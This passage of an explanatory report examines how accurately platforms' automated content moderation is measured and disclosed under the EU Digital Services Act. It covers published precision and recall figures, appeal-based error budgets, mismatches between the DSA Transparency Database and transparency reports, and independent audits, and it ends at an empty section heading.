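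This rate helps show how much harmful material reaches people, but it does not measure recall. It rises when users upload more violating material or when some of it becomes popular, even if the software catches the same share. Meta publishes a similar measure, called prevalence. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, prevalence rose from 0.15–0.16 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to real-world events.

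### Wrong by whose rules

Precision and recall both depend on who decides which posts break the rules, and by what standard. Platforms measure both against their own rules. If the policy on graphic violence had no exception for documentation, removing the clip of the air strike would count as correct, however valuable the footage was as evidence. A platform could raise its precision without changing the software by widening a rule to cover posts the software had been removing by mistake.

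Reviewers applying national law or human rights standards would judge some posts differently from reviewers applying a platform's rules. Measuring error against that law or those standards requires a second set of judgements by people trained in them. A platform's published precision therefore measures only whether the software applied the company's rules as the company interprets them.

Platforms have difficulty measuring their own mistakes because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the people who measure errors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring. If everyone misreads a rule in the same way, the error doesn't appear in the figures. This risk may grow as AI takes over part of the measuring, a change Meta announced in March 2026 for its prevalence estimates. If the model that labels the sample makes the same mistakes as the model that moderates, those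 mistakes will count as correct decisions.

### The first harmonised European figures

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Since July 2025, a common template has specified accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, along with the method used to calculate them. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions to remove a post or leave it up that were right.

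The first reports in this format came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. (A second round followed in August.) *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures of the eight largest social media platforms. The last column below, which is not in the paper, follows from the other three, provided the platform calculated all of them on the same posts.

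| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | none fits |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
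| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Facebook's software missed almost half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 1.00 because violations are rare. In the example of a million posts, which used Facebook's precision and recall, the software leaves up 480 violations and removes about 22 harmless posts. That is about 502 wrong decisions, or an accuracy of about 99.95 percent. Software that never removed anything would be 99.9 percent accurate.

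The YouTube figures for user content are an extreme case. A recall of 0.0015 means that the software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. If about 1 percent of the posts broke the rules, as the other figures imply, software that removed nothing would also have been 98.92 percent accurate. Trujillo and colleagues do not explain the low recall, but it may reflect how YouTube counted violations as caught. Google describes technology that sends suspected violations to human reviewers and acts automatically only in some cases. If YouTube counted only what software removed by itself, recall would mostly reflect how the company divides the work between software and people.

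The last column is calculated as follows. If a share *s* of posts breaks the rules, and the software has recall *r* and precision *p*, the missed violations are *s*(1 − *r*) of all posts and the wrong removals are *sr*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Together they must equal one minus the accuracy. For TikTok, this gives *s* as about 0.96. TikTok removes only about 0.5 percent of videos uploaded worldwide, so these figures can hardly describe all uploads. They probably describe posts that the system had already flagged as suspect. Removing every such post would have been right about 96 percent of the time, compared with TikTok's reported accuracy of 91.8 percent.

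If so, TikTok's recall of 0.938 does not account for violations that its software did not detect. The same may be true of the figures from X and Pinterest. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may look worse only because Meta searched for missed violations among ordinary posts, which is a much harder test. Ranking the platforms by recall could therefore favor those that searched least.

Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84, but with that precision and recall, accuracy cannot fall below about 0.89, whatever share of posts break the rules. Snapchat may have used different sets of posts, a different definition of accuracy or averages over countries. Platforms' error rates are not yet easy to compare, although the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the common format makes it easy to compare the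 volume of their moderation decisions.

Meta's worldwide precision figures are lower than its European ones. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision as more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026 it averaged around 91 and 92 percent. The European figures of 96 and 97 percent cover only automatic removals. Software may be more precise than people because it handles the clearest cases, or Meta's moderation may be better in Europe than elsewhere. The announcement gives neither a sample size nor a margin of error, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gap is real.

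### Error by language

Article 42(2)(c) of the DSA requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. An overall figure can hide a high error rate in small languages. Suppose 98 percent of removals are in widely spoken languages, with a precision of 96.5 percent, and the rest are in small languages, with a precision of 70 percent. Overall precision is still 96 percent, although three in ten removals in the small languages are wrong.

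Few platforms complied fully. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 languages, LinkedIn on 22 and X on seven, though elsewhere in the paper they describe LinkedIn's figures as broken down by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it used countries as a proxy because it generally does not track the language of posts. Country is a poor proxy for language in Belgium, which has three official languages, or for Russian speakers in Latvia.

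Trujillo and colleagues do not publish the values for each language, so the evidence about smaller languages remains indirect, and some of it concerns staffing. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, reports that Facebook and Instagram together listed 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish, three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. None of the eight platforms had moderators for all 24 languages. Google reported that 246 people reviewed YouTube videos in German in the first half of 2025, six in Slovak and none in Maltese.

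Low staffing limits how well a platform can measure its errors, though it does not prove a high error rate, since users also post less in these languages. Meta has only one Maltese speaker, so it cannot have two moderators judge a Maltese post independently, and that person may be checking her own removals. Facebook reported accuracy figures for 24 languages but had moderators for only 23. Somebody outside the listed staff may have judged the posts in the remaining language, or Meta may have relied on translation. A reader needs to know which, because a translation can lose the slang or irony that made the software err.

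Native speakers from outside the company could measure the error rate of automated decisions directly by judging a random sample of posts. Slovak would be a good language to start with, because Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with most of the decisions to leave up posts that digiQ had reported.

### What successful appeals can prove

Platforms already count appeals, but these counts cannot replace a sample of decisions for estimating the error rate. Davy gives an example in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had evidently removed more harmless posts than before, but how many more is unknown because people differ in how readily they appeal.

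Agarwal and colleagues therefore use appeals only to set a minimum for the number of wrong removals. Each time a platform reverses a removal because the original decision was wrong, it admits one error, so there must be at least as many wrong removals as reversals of this kind, no matter who appealed or why.

The check compares this minimum with an error budget, the share of wrong removals that a platform says in advance it will tolerate. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts and declares a budget of 3 percent, or 30,000 wrong removals. It then reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. Some reversals may themselves be mistakes or gestures of goodwill, rather than genuine concessions that the removal was wrong. But the platform can have stayed within its budget only if at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals, or 36.2 percent, were not genuine concessions. In general, a platform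 exceeded its budget if (1 − *ε*)*R*/*D* > *b*, where *D* is the number of removals, *R* the number of reversals, *ε* the share of reversals that were not genuine concessions and *b* the error budget.

A platform can detect a breach before every appeal is decided, because a partial count of reversals is still a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. In the example, the breach would be visible once about 64 percent of the eventual reversals had come in. A worse system would show a breach sooner; with 150,000 eventual reversals, 20 percent of them would be enough.

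The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- **The counts match.** Every reversal must undo one of the million removals, and each removal can count only once. Reversals recorded in the same half-year will not do, since some concern earlier removals.
- **The second decision answers the same question.** The appeal reviewer must judge the same evidence under the same version of the policy, and be no more lenient. If the woman who posted the air-strike clip wins by proving that she filmed it herself, the reversal does not count.
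- **The concession is genuine.** The share of reversals that were mistakes, favours or results of a later policy change must be below the break-even value, here 36.2 percent.
- **The target is real.** The platform must have fixed it beforehand, for this set of removals. Missing a long-term ambition in one half-year proves much less.

Published figures seldom meet the first two assumptions. Google counted 247,357 reversed decisions for YouTube in the first half of 2025, but some of the complaints dated from before that period, and decisions could be reversed because users supplied new information. Most of the reversals restored creators' ability to earn money from their videos, not the videos themselves. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives figures closer to the paper's example. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in that quarter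 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8 percent. If the assumptions held, TikTok's precision was at most 95.2 percent. This is compatible with the 97.6 percent that TikTok reported for automatic removals in the EU, because the worldwide figure includes removals by people, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched counts to be the most likely cause of an apparent breach. For example, a platform's table of restored posts may combine posts restored on appeal with posts that engineers restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. Finding such a mismatch would still be useful, because a platform that cannot match its reversals to its removals does not know which posts its published precision figure covers.

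The paper summarises two earlier proposals and differs from both. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) interpret "accuracy" in the DSA as precision and recall, and estimate both from random samples without using appeals. Their method can show good performance as well as bad, but it requires re-reviewing thousands of posts. Schwemer (2024) starts from complaints, notes that they understate errors because many people never appeal, and proposes estimating the share of wrong decisions that nobody contested. The result depends heavily on that estimate. For example, 47,000 reversals would mean 94,000 errors if half of the people with wrongly removed posts appealed successfully, but 470,000 if a tenth did. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this estimate by making no claim about the total number of errors.

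### A ceiling on recall

User reports also put an upper limit on recall. When a user reports a post that the software left up, and the platform then removes it under the same rules and on the same evidence, the platform confirms a miss. If it removed a million posts and later confirmed 140,000 misses, recall cannot exceed 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 87.7 percent, even if every removal was right. Subtracting the 47,000 removals it reversed on appeal lowers the limit to 87.2 percent. This would show that the platform fell short of a 95 percent target, without anyone having to search a random sample for violations. In general, a platform cannot have reached 95 percent recall if confirmed misses exceed about 5.3 percent of removals.

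This limit is easier to get wrong than the one based on appeals. The million removals must include every rule-breaking post removed in the area being measured, whichever team or program removed it. If a separate system removed another million, the real ceiling would be about 93 percent, higher than the one calculated. The ratio also rises when removals fall for unrelated reasons, such as the platform narrowing a rule. The confirmed misses also need checking, since a platform may remove a reported post by mistake.

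### Why a clean result proves nothing

Reversals may stay below the error budget because the platform made few mistakes or because users appealed few of them. In the second quarter of 2020, for example, YouTube's users appealed just under 3 percent of removals. Had YouTube declared an error budget of 3 percent, reversals could not have exceeded it even if the company had granted every appeal. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such results "uninformative" and to set the criterion for doing so before they look at the data.

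A platform can undermine a check based on successful appeals by rejecting more of them, which reduces the number of reversals without correcting any wrong removals. The check gives less protection to groups whose members seldom appeal, and it cannot detect discrimination. The count of reversals also omits users who cannot appeal effectively because their notices were vague.

To judge the quality of automated removals, a platform must compare an audit's result with a fixed target. Agarwal and colleagues first built an alarm that instead compared the number of reversals with the largest number of wrong removals consistent with an audit sample, and concluded that it does not work as a test of quality. Suppose an audit finds that at most 50,000 of a million removals were wrong, and the platform reverses 47,000. The alarm does not go off. If the software gets much worse, a sound audit may allow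 for 200,000 wrong removals, and 180,000 reversals will still not set off the alarm. It goes off only when the audit or the records are faulty, or when the sample happens to be unrepresentative, so it is useful only for detecting those problems.

### Why EU law gives the check nothing to test

EU law requires platforms to report how accurate their systems were, but not to declare beforehand how accurate they should be. A reported precision of 0.96 cannot miss a target if there was none. The law also leaves open what a platform may calculate "accuracy" from. Agarwal and colleagues identify three possibilities:

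| Basis for "accuracy" | Cost to the platform | Whether appeals can contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of complaints | Almost none | No, because it comes from the same records |
| Expert re-review of a sample | Substantial and recurring | Yes, if the platform also declared a target |
| A description in words | None | No, because there is no figure |

The easiest way to estimate how often automated decisions are wrong is to use the outcomes of complaints. Any target based on them is circular, because a platform can improve its result by rejecting more complaints. The paper names no platform that does this, but TikTok's early reports are an example. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined accuracy as the share of appealed videos and ads that the company did not reinstate, which was about 94 percent in September 2023. For the following quarter, TikTok covered more kinds of automated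 action, redefined accuracy as the share of decisions "upheld or maintained", and reported 98.6 percent. The new definition seems to count every removal that nobody appealed as correct.

In August 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2 percent for the first half of that year without defining accuracy. Under the common template, TikTok's accuracy for the second half was 91.8 percent. Differences in how accuracy was measured could account for both the software's apparent large improvement in 2023 and its apparent sharp decline in 2025.

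According to Davy, an expert group commissioned by Facebook called on the company in 2019 to publish precision and recall, and advised that reversal rates on appeal "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Davy also criticises the DSA for asking mainly for counts of removals and complaints, and Meta for publishing no precision estimate. Meta now publishes one, and the common template partly addresses the criticism of the DSA by naming precision and recall. But the template does not require platforms to calculate these figures from a random sample.

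Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish an error budget for each defined set of removals, such as one policy area in one language. Platforms would have to set the budget in advance, independently of complaints, and publish it alongside the number of removals, reversals and confirmed misses. Because platforms might choose budgets too generous to ever exceed, the paper suggests requiring them to publish the same target they use internally, with a reason for every change. Outsiders would have trouble verifying that the published and internal targets matched. Still, a platform that publicly tolerated 20 percent wrong removals would have to defend that number, which no platform has to do now.

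The proposal comes from employees of a company that would have to comply with it. The paper is theoretical, uses no platform's internal records, and does not show that reversals ever exceed a realistic error budget in practice. If they rarely do, the check will be valid but seldom useful. The paper includes a protocol for testing this, and a platform could start with a single past set of removals if it had set a target for them at the time.

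## Checking a platform's published records against each other

Outsiders cannot randomly sample a platform's removals, but anyone can download what the platform has published about them. In the EU, very large platforms send an entry about each decision to the Transparency Database, the European Commission's public collection of statements of reasons, and publish totals for the same decisions in a transparency report twice a year. If the entries and the totals don't match, either the platform made a mistake or it counted different things in each.

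### One decision in the database

By September 2026, according to the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms had filed 3.8 billion entries in six months and labelled 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. The most common category was a catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields that platforms fill in. If a platform's software removed the clip of the air strike, the main fields might read as follows:

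| Field | Entry for the clip | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Yes |
| Ground | Incompatible with the platform's terms | Yes |
| Clause and explanation | Section 4.2, close-up footage of dead bodies | Yes |
| Facts relied on | Software detected dead bodies in the video | Yes |
| Category | Violence | Yes |
| Type of content | Video | Yes |
| Language | (blank) | No |
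| Date posted and date restricted | 4 May and 4 May | Yes |
| Countries | All EU countries | Yes |
| Source | The platform's own initiative | Yes |
| Detected by software | Yes | Yes |
| Decided by software | Fully (the alternatives are "partially" and "not") | Yes |
| Identifier | A code that the platform assigns | Yes |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the entry does not include the video. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the clip shows bodies or rubble, or whether the user cited the exception for documentation in the caption. If the software removed a propaganda film on the same day for the same stated reason, the two entries could be identical apart from the identifier, even though only one of the removals was right. The schema also has no field for the classifier's score or the outcome of a complaint, so the entry would not show that the user later got her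 clip back.

The database rejects an entry that lacks a required field, but it accepts any permitted value, even if it is inaccurate. The official documentation lists three permitted answers to whether software made the decision, but its example of an error message lists only "Yes" and "No" as valid.

### How to compare entries with totals

The transparency reports cover January to June and July to December. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires very large platforms to publish each report within two months, in a format that software can read. It allows corrected versions if platforms mark them and keep the old ones online. Snapchat's owner, Snap, published a corrected version, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), on 1 April, less than five weeks after the original.

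Before July 2025, each platform used its own categories in these reports. The Berlin research institute HIIG noted that LinkedIn used "Illegal or harmful speech", Facebook used "Hate speech", and Pinterest listed the specific laws that a post supposedly broke. The reports and the database now share one set of categories. The European Commission pointed out in March 2026 that this allows outsiders to compare them at scale.

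Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, proposed making this comparison a standard procedure. With the common format, it can run as follows:

1. Choose a total from the report, such as the number of posts the platform restricted on its own initiative, and note the version of the report.
2. Select the database entries for decisions taken in the same half-year. The Commission sorts its files by the day an entry arrived, so this means searching later files for late entries too.
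3. Keep only entries with the same ground (illegality or the platform's terms) and the same source (the platform's own initiative, a user's notice or a notice from a trusted flagger, an expert organisation whose notices get priority).
4. Compare the counts.
5. If the counts roughly agree, compare the share of decisions that the platform attributes to software. If they don't agree, the two shares may describe different decisions.

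Little time is left to check the first reports in the common format against the daily files. The Commission keeps each daily file online for 18 months, so it is due to start removing the July 2025 files from the download page in late December 2026. The reports stay public for five years, but once the files are gone, only the Commission, which archives them, and people who saved copies will be able to repeat the comparison.

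### What 630 million entries showed

In the same study that collected the accuracy figures, Trujillo and colleagues gathered all 630.27 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' reports for that period. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, which make up the vast majority of most platforms' entries.

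| Platform | Entries in the database | Actions in the report | Actions reported per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | about 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | about 29 |
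| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | about 180 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 1.0 |
| X | none | 20.87 million | – |

YouTube filed one database entry for roughly every 180 actions it reported against users' content, yet its two counts for ads differ by less than 2 percent. The company can evidently keep the two records consistent for ads. Ads also make up 94 percent of YouTube's entries, so a researcher who uses the database to study how YouTube moderates videos is mostly looking at data on ads.

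X filed only about 220,000 database entries, all about illegal content. It labelled almost all of the posts as synthetic media and only a few dozen as text. It also reported making nearly every decision without software, on the same day that the user posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. X may have wrongly entered the date of its decision as the date of the post, which would make every action look almost instant. X's transparency report, by contrast, was detailed and consistent. The researchers gave it 4.67 points out of 5, the same score as the reports of Facebook and Instagram, but gave X's database entries the minimum of 1. They suspect that separate teams produce the two records.

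Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entry as fully automated. Counting "partially" and "fully" automated entries together made the difference between Facebook's report and its database entries fairly small. Meta therefore probably uses "partially" for many decisions that it attributes to software alone in its report.

Large differences remained for Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube. The researchers measured them with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ as |2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂| and runs from 0 to about 3.14. A significance test would be useless here, because with this many entries even a trivial difference is statistically significant. YouTube's ads scored 1.5, which is about the difference between 90 percent and 23 percent. YouTube reported nearly the same number of actions against ads in both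 records, but very different numbers of automated ones.

The records of users' notices also did not match. Snapchat filed 1.76 million entries for actions that followed a notice under Article 16 of the DSA, which covers reporting illegal content, but counted 2,961 in its report. YouTube reported 84 actions after notices from trusted flaggers but filed only one entry for such actions.

The DSA requires platforms to file their entries "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat generally did so on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days.

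### Which mismatches are harmless

Some of these gaps could arise without concealment, for example through late filing, because Trujillo and colleagues collected entries by the date platforms sent them. At TikTok, a typical delay of 17.6 days would push roughly a tenth of the half-year's decisions past the end of December, though late entries for June decisions would partly offset this. But TikTok's entries fall 35 percent short of its reported total, so delay alone cannot explain the gap.

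Article 17's exemption for spam may matter more, because it lets a platform count spam removals in its report without filing entries for them. If most of the 29.95 million actions YouTube reported concerned spam, the missing entries might not break any rule. YouTube could settle this by stating how many of those actions concerned spam.

Mislabelling is a likely explanation for Snapchat's notices. According to Tessa, Amram and colleagues, Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers" before the EU had established that role, apparently because it had an internal programme of the same name. It may also have filed ordinary user complaints as Article 16 notices. But Snapchat's entries total 2.45 million, an eighth of the own-initiative actions in its report, so relabelling them would not close that gap.

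The design of the database also causes some confusion. Its list of content types has no option for a whole account, so Meta put more than three quarters of its entries under "other" and described them as accounts.

Other mismatches obstruct oversight whatever their cause. If a platform filed no entry for removing the woman's clip, a researcher looking for a pattern in removals of war footage would never count it. Because Meta marked nothing as fully automated, nobody can pick out the decisions that no person reviewed from Facebook's 184 million entries, and those are the decisions an overseer would most want to sample. X's delays mean that an outsider monitoring the database for signs of a faulty software update would typically see them a month late, after many users had lost their posts.

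The numbers in a platform's two records can differ, but to be accountable the platform needs to show how to get from one to the other, for example by subtracting spam and adding late entries. An overseer could then treat any unexplained difference as a reason to investigate.

### Four reports from Instagram

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) checks whether the numbers in each of Instagram's first four transparency reports under the DSA add up, match the database, and change plausibly from one report to the next. All four reports predate the common format.

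In Instagram's first report, the listed categories accounted for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals. Instagram had labelled the total as including "other violations", so the figures were consistent, but 94 percent of the removals had no stated rule. The second report added a category for spam, with 29.6 million removals, and the unexplained remainder fell to 1.4 million. Much of the remainder in the first report was probably spam too.

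The researchers then compared the number of accounts that Instagram said it had terminated with the number in the database:

| Report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 million | 0.1 million |
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

The first gap means little, since the database only opened in September 2023. The change of direction in the fourth report is harder to explain. Sekwenz and colleagues note that Instagram's database entries refer to account "restrictions", which could include temporary suspensions. This would explain why the database had more cases than the fourth report, but not why it had fewer than the second and third. They also report that the accounting firm EY, which audited Instagram in 2024, found that the company had no fully standardised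 process for reconciling the two records.

Over the four reports, total removals fell from 76.3 million to 37.0 million, then to 12.1 million and 6.8 million, and Instagram did not explain why. Removals of violent and graphic content rose from about 10,000 in the first report to 105,000 in the second. The researchers suggest that the war in Gaza may have contributed. More violent posts would lead to more correct removals. A lower threshold for removal would have produced the same rise but probably with more wrong removals, a difference that matters to someone whose footage of an air strike disappeared.

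A comparison of two later studies shows a similar break. Instagram filed about 38 million entries a month between March and October 2024, but about 9 million a month in the second half of 2025. Meta's decision in January 2025 to reduce automated detection could explain this fall, but Facebook's entries fell only from about 33 million to 31 million a month, even though it shares Instagram's moderation procedures and staff. An outsider can't tell whether Instagram moderated less or counted differently.

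### Elections and languages

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion entries in the database from the months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Several platforms had described special measures for the elections in their risk assessments, and TikTok had created new automatic ones. The researchers looked for changes in the daily number of decisions and in the time between a post and its restriction, and found no meaningful sign that platforms had adapted.

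They acknowledge that this could be because the platforms changed little or because the database did not show the changes they made. TikTok filed about 2.6 million entries a day in this period, so even several thousand extra removals of election falsehoods would not have been visible in the daily total. Adding fact-checkers or placing official voting information in the app might not have produced any entries.

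In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that continuously monitors the database and raises an alarm when a chosen figure crosses a limit. They used it to compare moderation decisions across languages in the Google Play app store in December 2025. Software made over 90 percent of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share varied widely and often fell below 80 percent, but it approached 100 percent at weekends.

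The weekend pattern suggests that Google's German-speaking reviewers mostly work from Monday to Friday. Baumeister and colleagues think the differences between languages may reflect a shortage of fluent moderators and too much reliance on automation. That is plausible, but a high share of automated decisions does not imply a high error rate. Google may leave Italian posts to software because the software handles them well, or because few people at Google can check its decisions. The comparison is also limited because platforms may leave the language field blank and do not agree on what "automated" means. It can still help an overseer decide where to look. An overseer who could obtain the posts might compare German decisions from a Saturday with those from a Tuesday, to see whether the reviewers' absence affected the decisions.

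### Old complaints and a new workshop

The first studies of the DSA Transparency Database described its early months, and some of what they criticised has changed. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) found that platforms often cited their terms of service without naming the clause. In *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci audited the database's first 100 days and found that platforms left out many optional details and contradicted their own transparency reports. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) examined 439 million entries and found that platforms enforced most decisions automatically and in the same way across Europe.

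Since July 2025, the categories and reporting periods have matched, so differences between them can no longer explain contradictory figures. But vague grounds and blank optional fields were still common a year after the launch, and the 2026 comparison found that X's entries and Meta's automation labels had the same faults as in the first months. The format does not cause these faults. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each report against the template before publication, which would catch errors such as TikTok's use of country codes in place of language codes, but not a false statement in the correct format. Their other recommendation, a precise definition of fully and partially automated decisions, is therefore probably more important.

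On 2 December 2026, the European Commission discussed these problems with very large platforms, search engines and national regulators. Its account, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation*, lists data quality, the use of category labels and inconsistencies between the two records among the topics. Participants expressed their "willingness and commitment to cooperate". The account mentions no deadline for corrections and no agreed definition of automation.

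### Records that agree about wrong decisions

Tessa, Amram and colleagues write that their procedure tests whether a platform's statements are coherent, not whether they are accurate. Even accurate records do not show whether the moderation decisions were right. Suppose that software wrongly removes 40,000 videos documenting air strikes. The platform files 40,000 entries on time, labels them all as fully automated and includes the same removals in its report. The cross-check finds nothing wrong, because both records accurately describe bad decisions. Conversely, X's poor entries are not evidence that X moderates badly.

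Agreement between two records is especially weak evidence of accuracy if the platform produces both from the same internal log, because an error in the log will appear in both. Comparing a record with a figure that the platform does not control is a better test. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues generously added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million tourists to the population, and YouTube's figure was still 65 percent higher than the total.

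The post itself is independent evidence for checking an individual decision. Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose that regulators and vetted researchers obtain posts under Article 40 of the DSA, have AI classify them, and compare the results with the database. The classifier would make mistakes, so people would still need to judge a sample. Requesting the posts behind random database entries would expose false reasons but miss every decision for which the platform filed no entry. To find those decisions, researchers or regulators should also sample the platform's internal log and look for the matching entries.

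## Auditing a moderation system from the inside

Finding out whether X's moderation is as poor as its database entries requires access to the posts, the log and the software. Article 37 of the DSA gives independent auditors that access. Every very large platform and search engine must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering the law's main duties, including those on notices, complaints and published error figures. Judging by the published reports, auditors have mostly used their access to check that procedures exist, and much less to find out how often the software is wrong.

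### The rules of the audit

The platform chooses its auditor, and the two sign a contract on scope, access and timetable. The European Commission set out detailed rules for these audits in a delegated regulation, a supplementary law it adopted in October 2023. As Zornetta explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), the platform must give the auditor access to its data, documents, algorithmic systems, testing environments, staff and premises, and may not interfere with the auditor's sampling. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty, based on relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence.

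For each duty, the auditor gives one of three opinions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor has remarks or recommends minor improvements, and "negative" means it did not comply. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the platform has one month to write an implementation report, in which it either accepts the recommendations or justifies doing something else.

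The regulation leaves open what auditors should measure against. They must check that a transparency report contains no material error that would make it misleading, but the regulation does not define a material error. If a platform reports a precision of 96 percent and an audit finds 93, one firm might dismiss the three-point gap, while another might object that wrong removals are 75 percent more common than reported. According to Zornetta, major audit firms complained before the rules took effect that this freedom would make audits hard to compare and could undermine auditors' independence.

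### Checking a control and testing a classifier

The first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques the standard offers: inspecting documents and systems, observing a procedure, questioning staff, asking third parties for confirmation, and repeating a procedure to see whether it works as documented.

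These techniques come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches mistakes, such as a rule that two managers must approve every new removal threshold. An auditor can read the rule, pick twenty threshold changes and look for two signatures on each. If all twenty have them, the control works. The clip of the air strike may still be removed, because two managers can approve a bad threshold, and a sensible threshold fails if the classifier scores documentary footage too high.

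To test the classifier, the auditor has to give it posts and count its mistakes. Suppose experts select 800 clips of air strikes that the exception for documentation clearly covers, half with Arabic captions and half with German ones. The auditor runs them through the version now in use, which removes 90 of the Arabic clips and 30 of the German ones. The removal rates differ by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five, and signatures could not have revealed this difference.

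The behavioural test is also limited, because it describes one version of the software on one day. If any engineer can change the threshold without approval, the result may be out of date within a week, and only a check of the controls would reveal that risk.

Auditors also use "substantive" testing, in which they examine individual outcomes instead of relying on controls. This comes closer to testing the classifier, but how close depends on what they examine. An auditor might confirm that each of 50 removal notices names a rule and gives a reason, without checking whether any of the removals was right.

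### The first audits of four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared the 2024 audit reports that the accounting firm EY wrote on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with the one that its competitor KPMG wrote on TikTok. They studied duties concerning recommender systems, advertising and child protection, so their findings are evidence about how auditors approach algorithms but only indirect evidence about content moderation.

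| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change what the recommender system shows them | EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | EY checked that the option existed and was easy to find | KPMG could not establish that the options had worked throughout the period |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to known minors | EY wrote that it had validated how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure | EY accepted the age that users had stated | KPMG gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
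| Target no advertising by sensitive data, such as health | EY checked that advertisers could not select such data | EY noted who was contractually responsible for the data | KPMG tested whether software blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

The same legal duty thus led to quite different tests. Checking that a setting exists is much easier than checking that it changes anything. KPMG gave TikTok negative opinions where the auditor admitted that it lacked evidence, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite comparable gaps. A platform can therefore look worse than its competitors because its auditor was more candid.

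Auditors also risk relying on what the system reports about itself. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34 percent of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have missed that these were false.

The comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. The researchers also favour their own method, which uses simulated users to test a platform from outside. But their description of the published work is specific enough to check against a later audit that did cover moderation.

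### How X's auditor tested moderation

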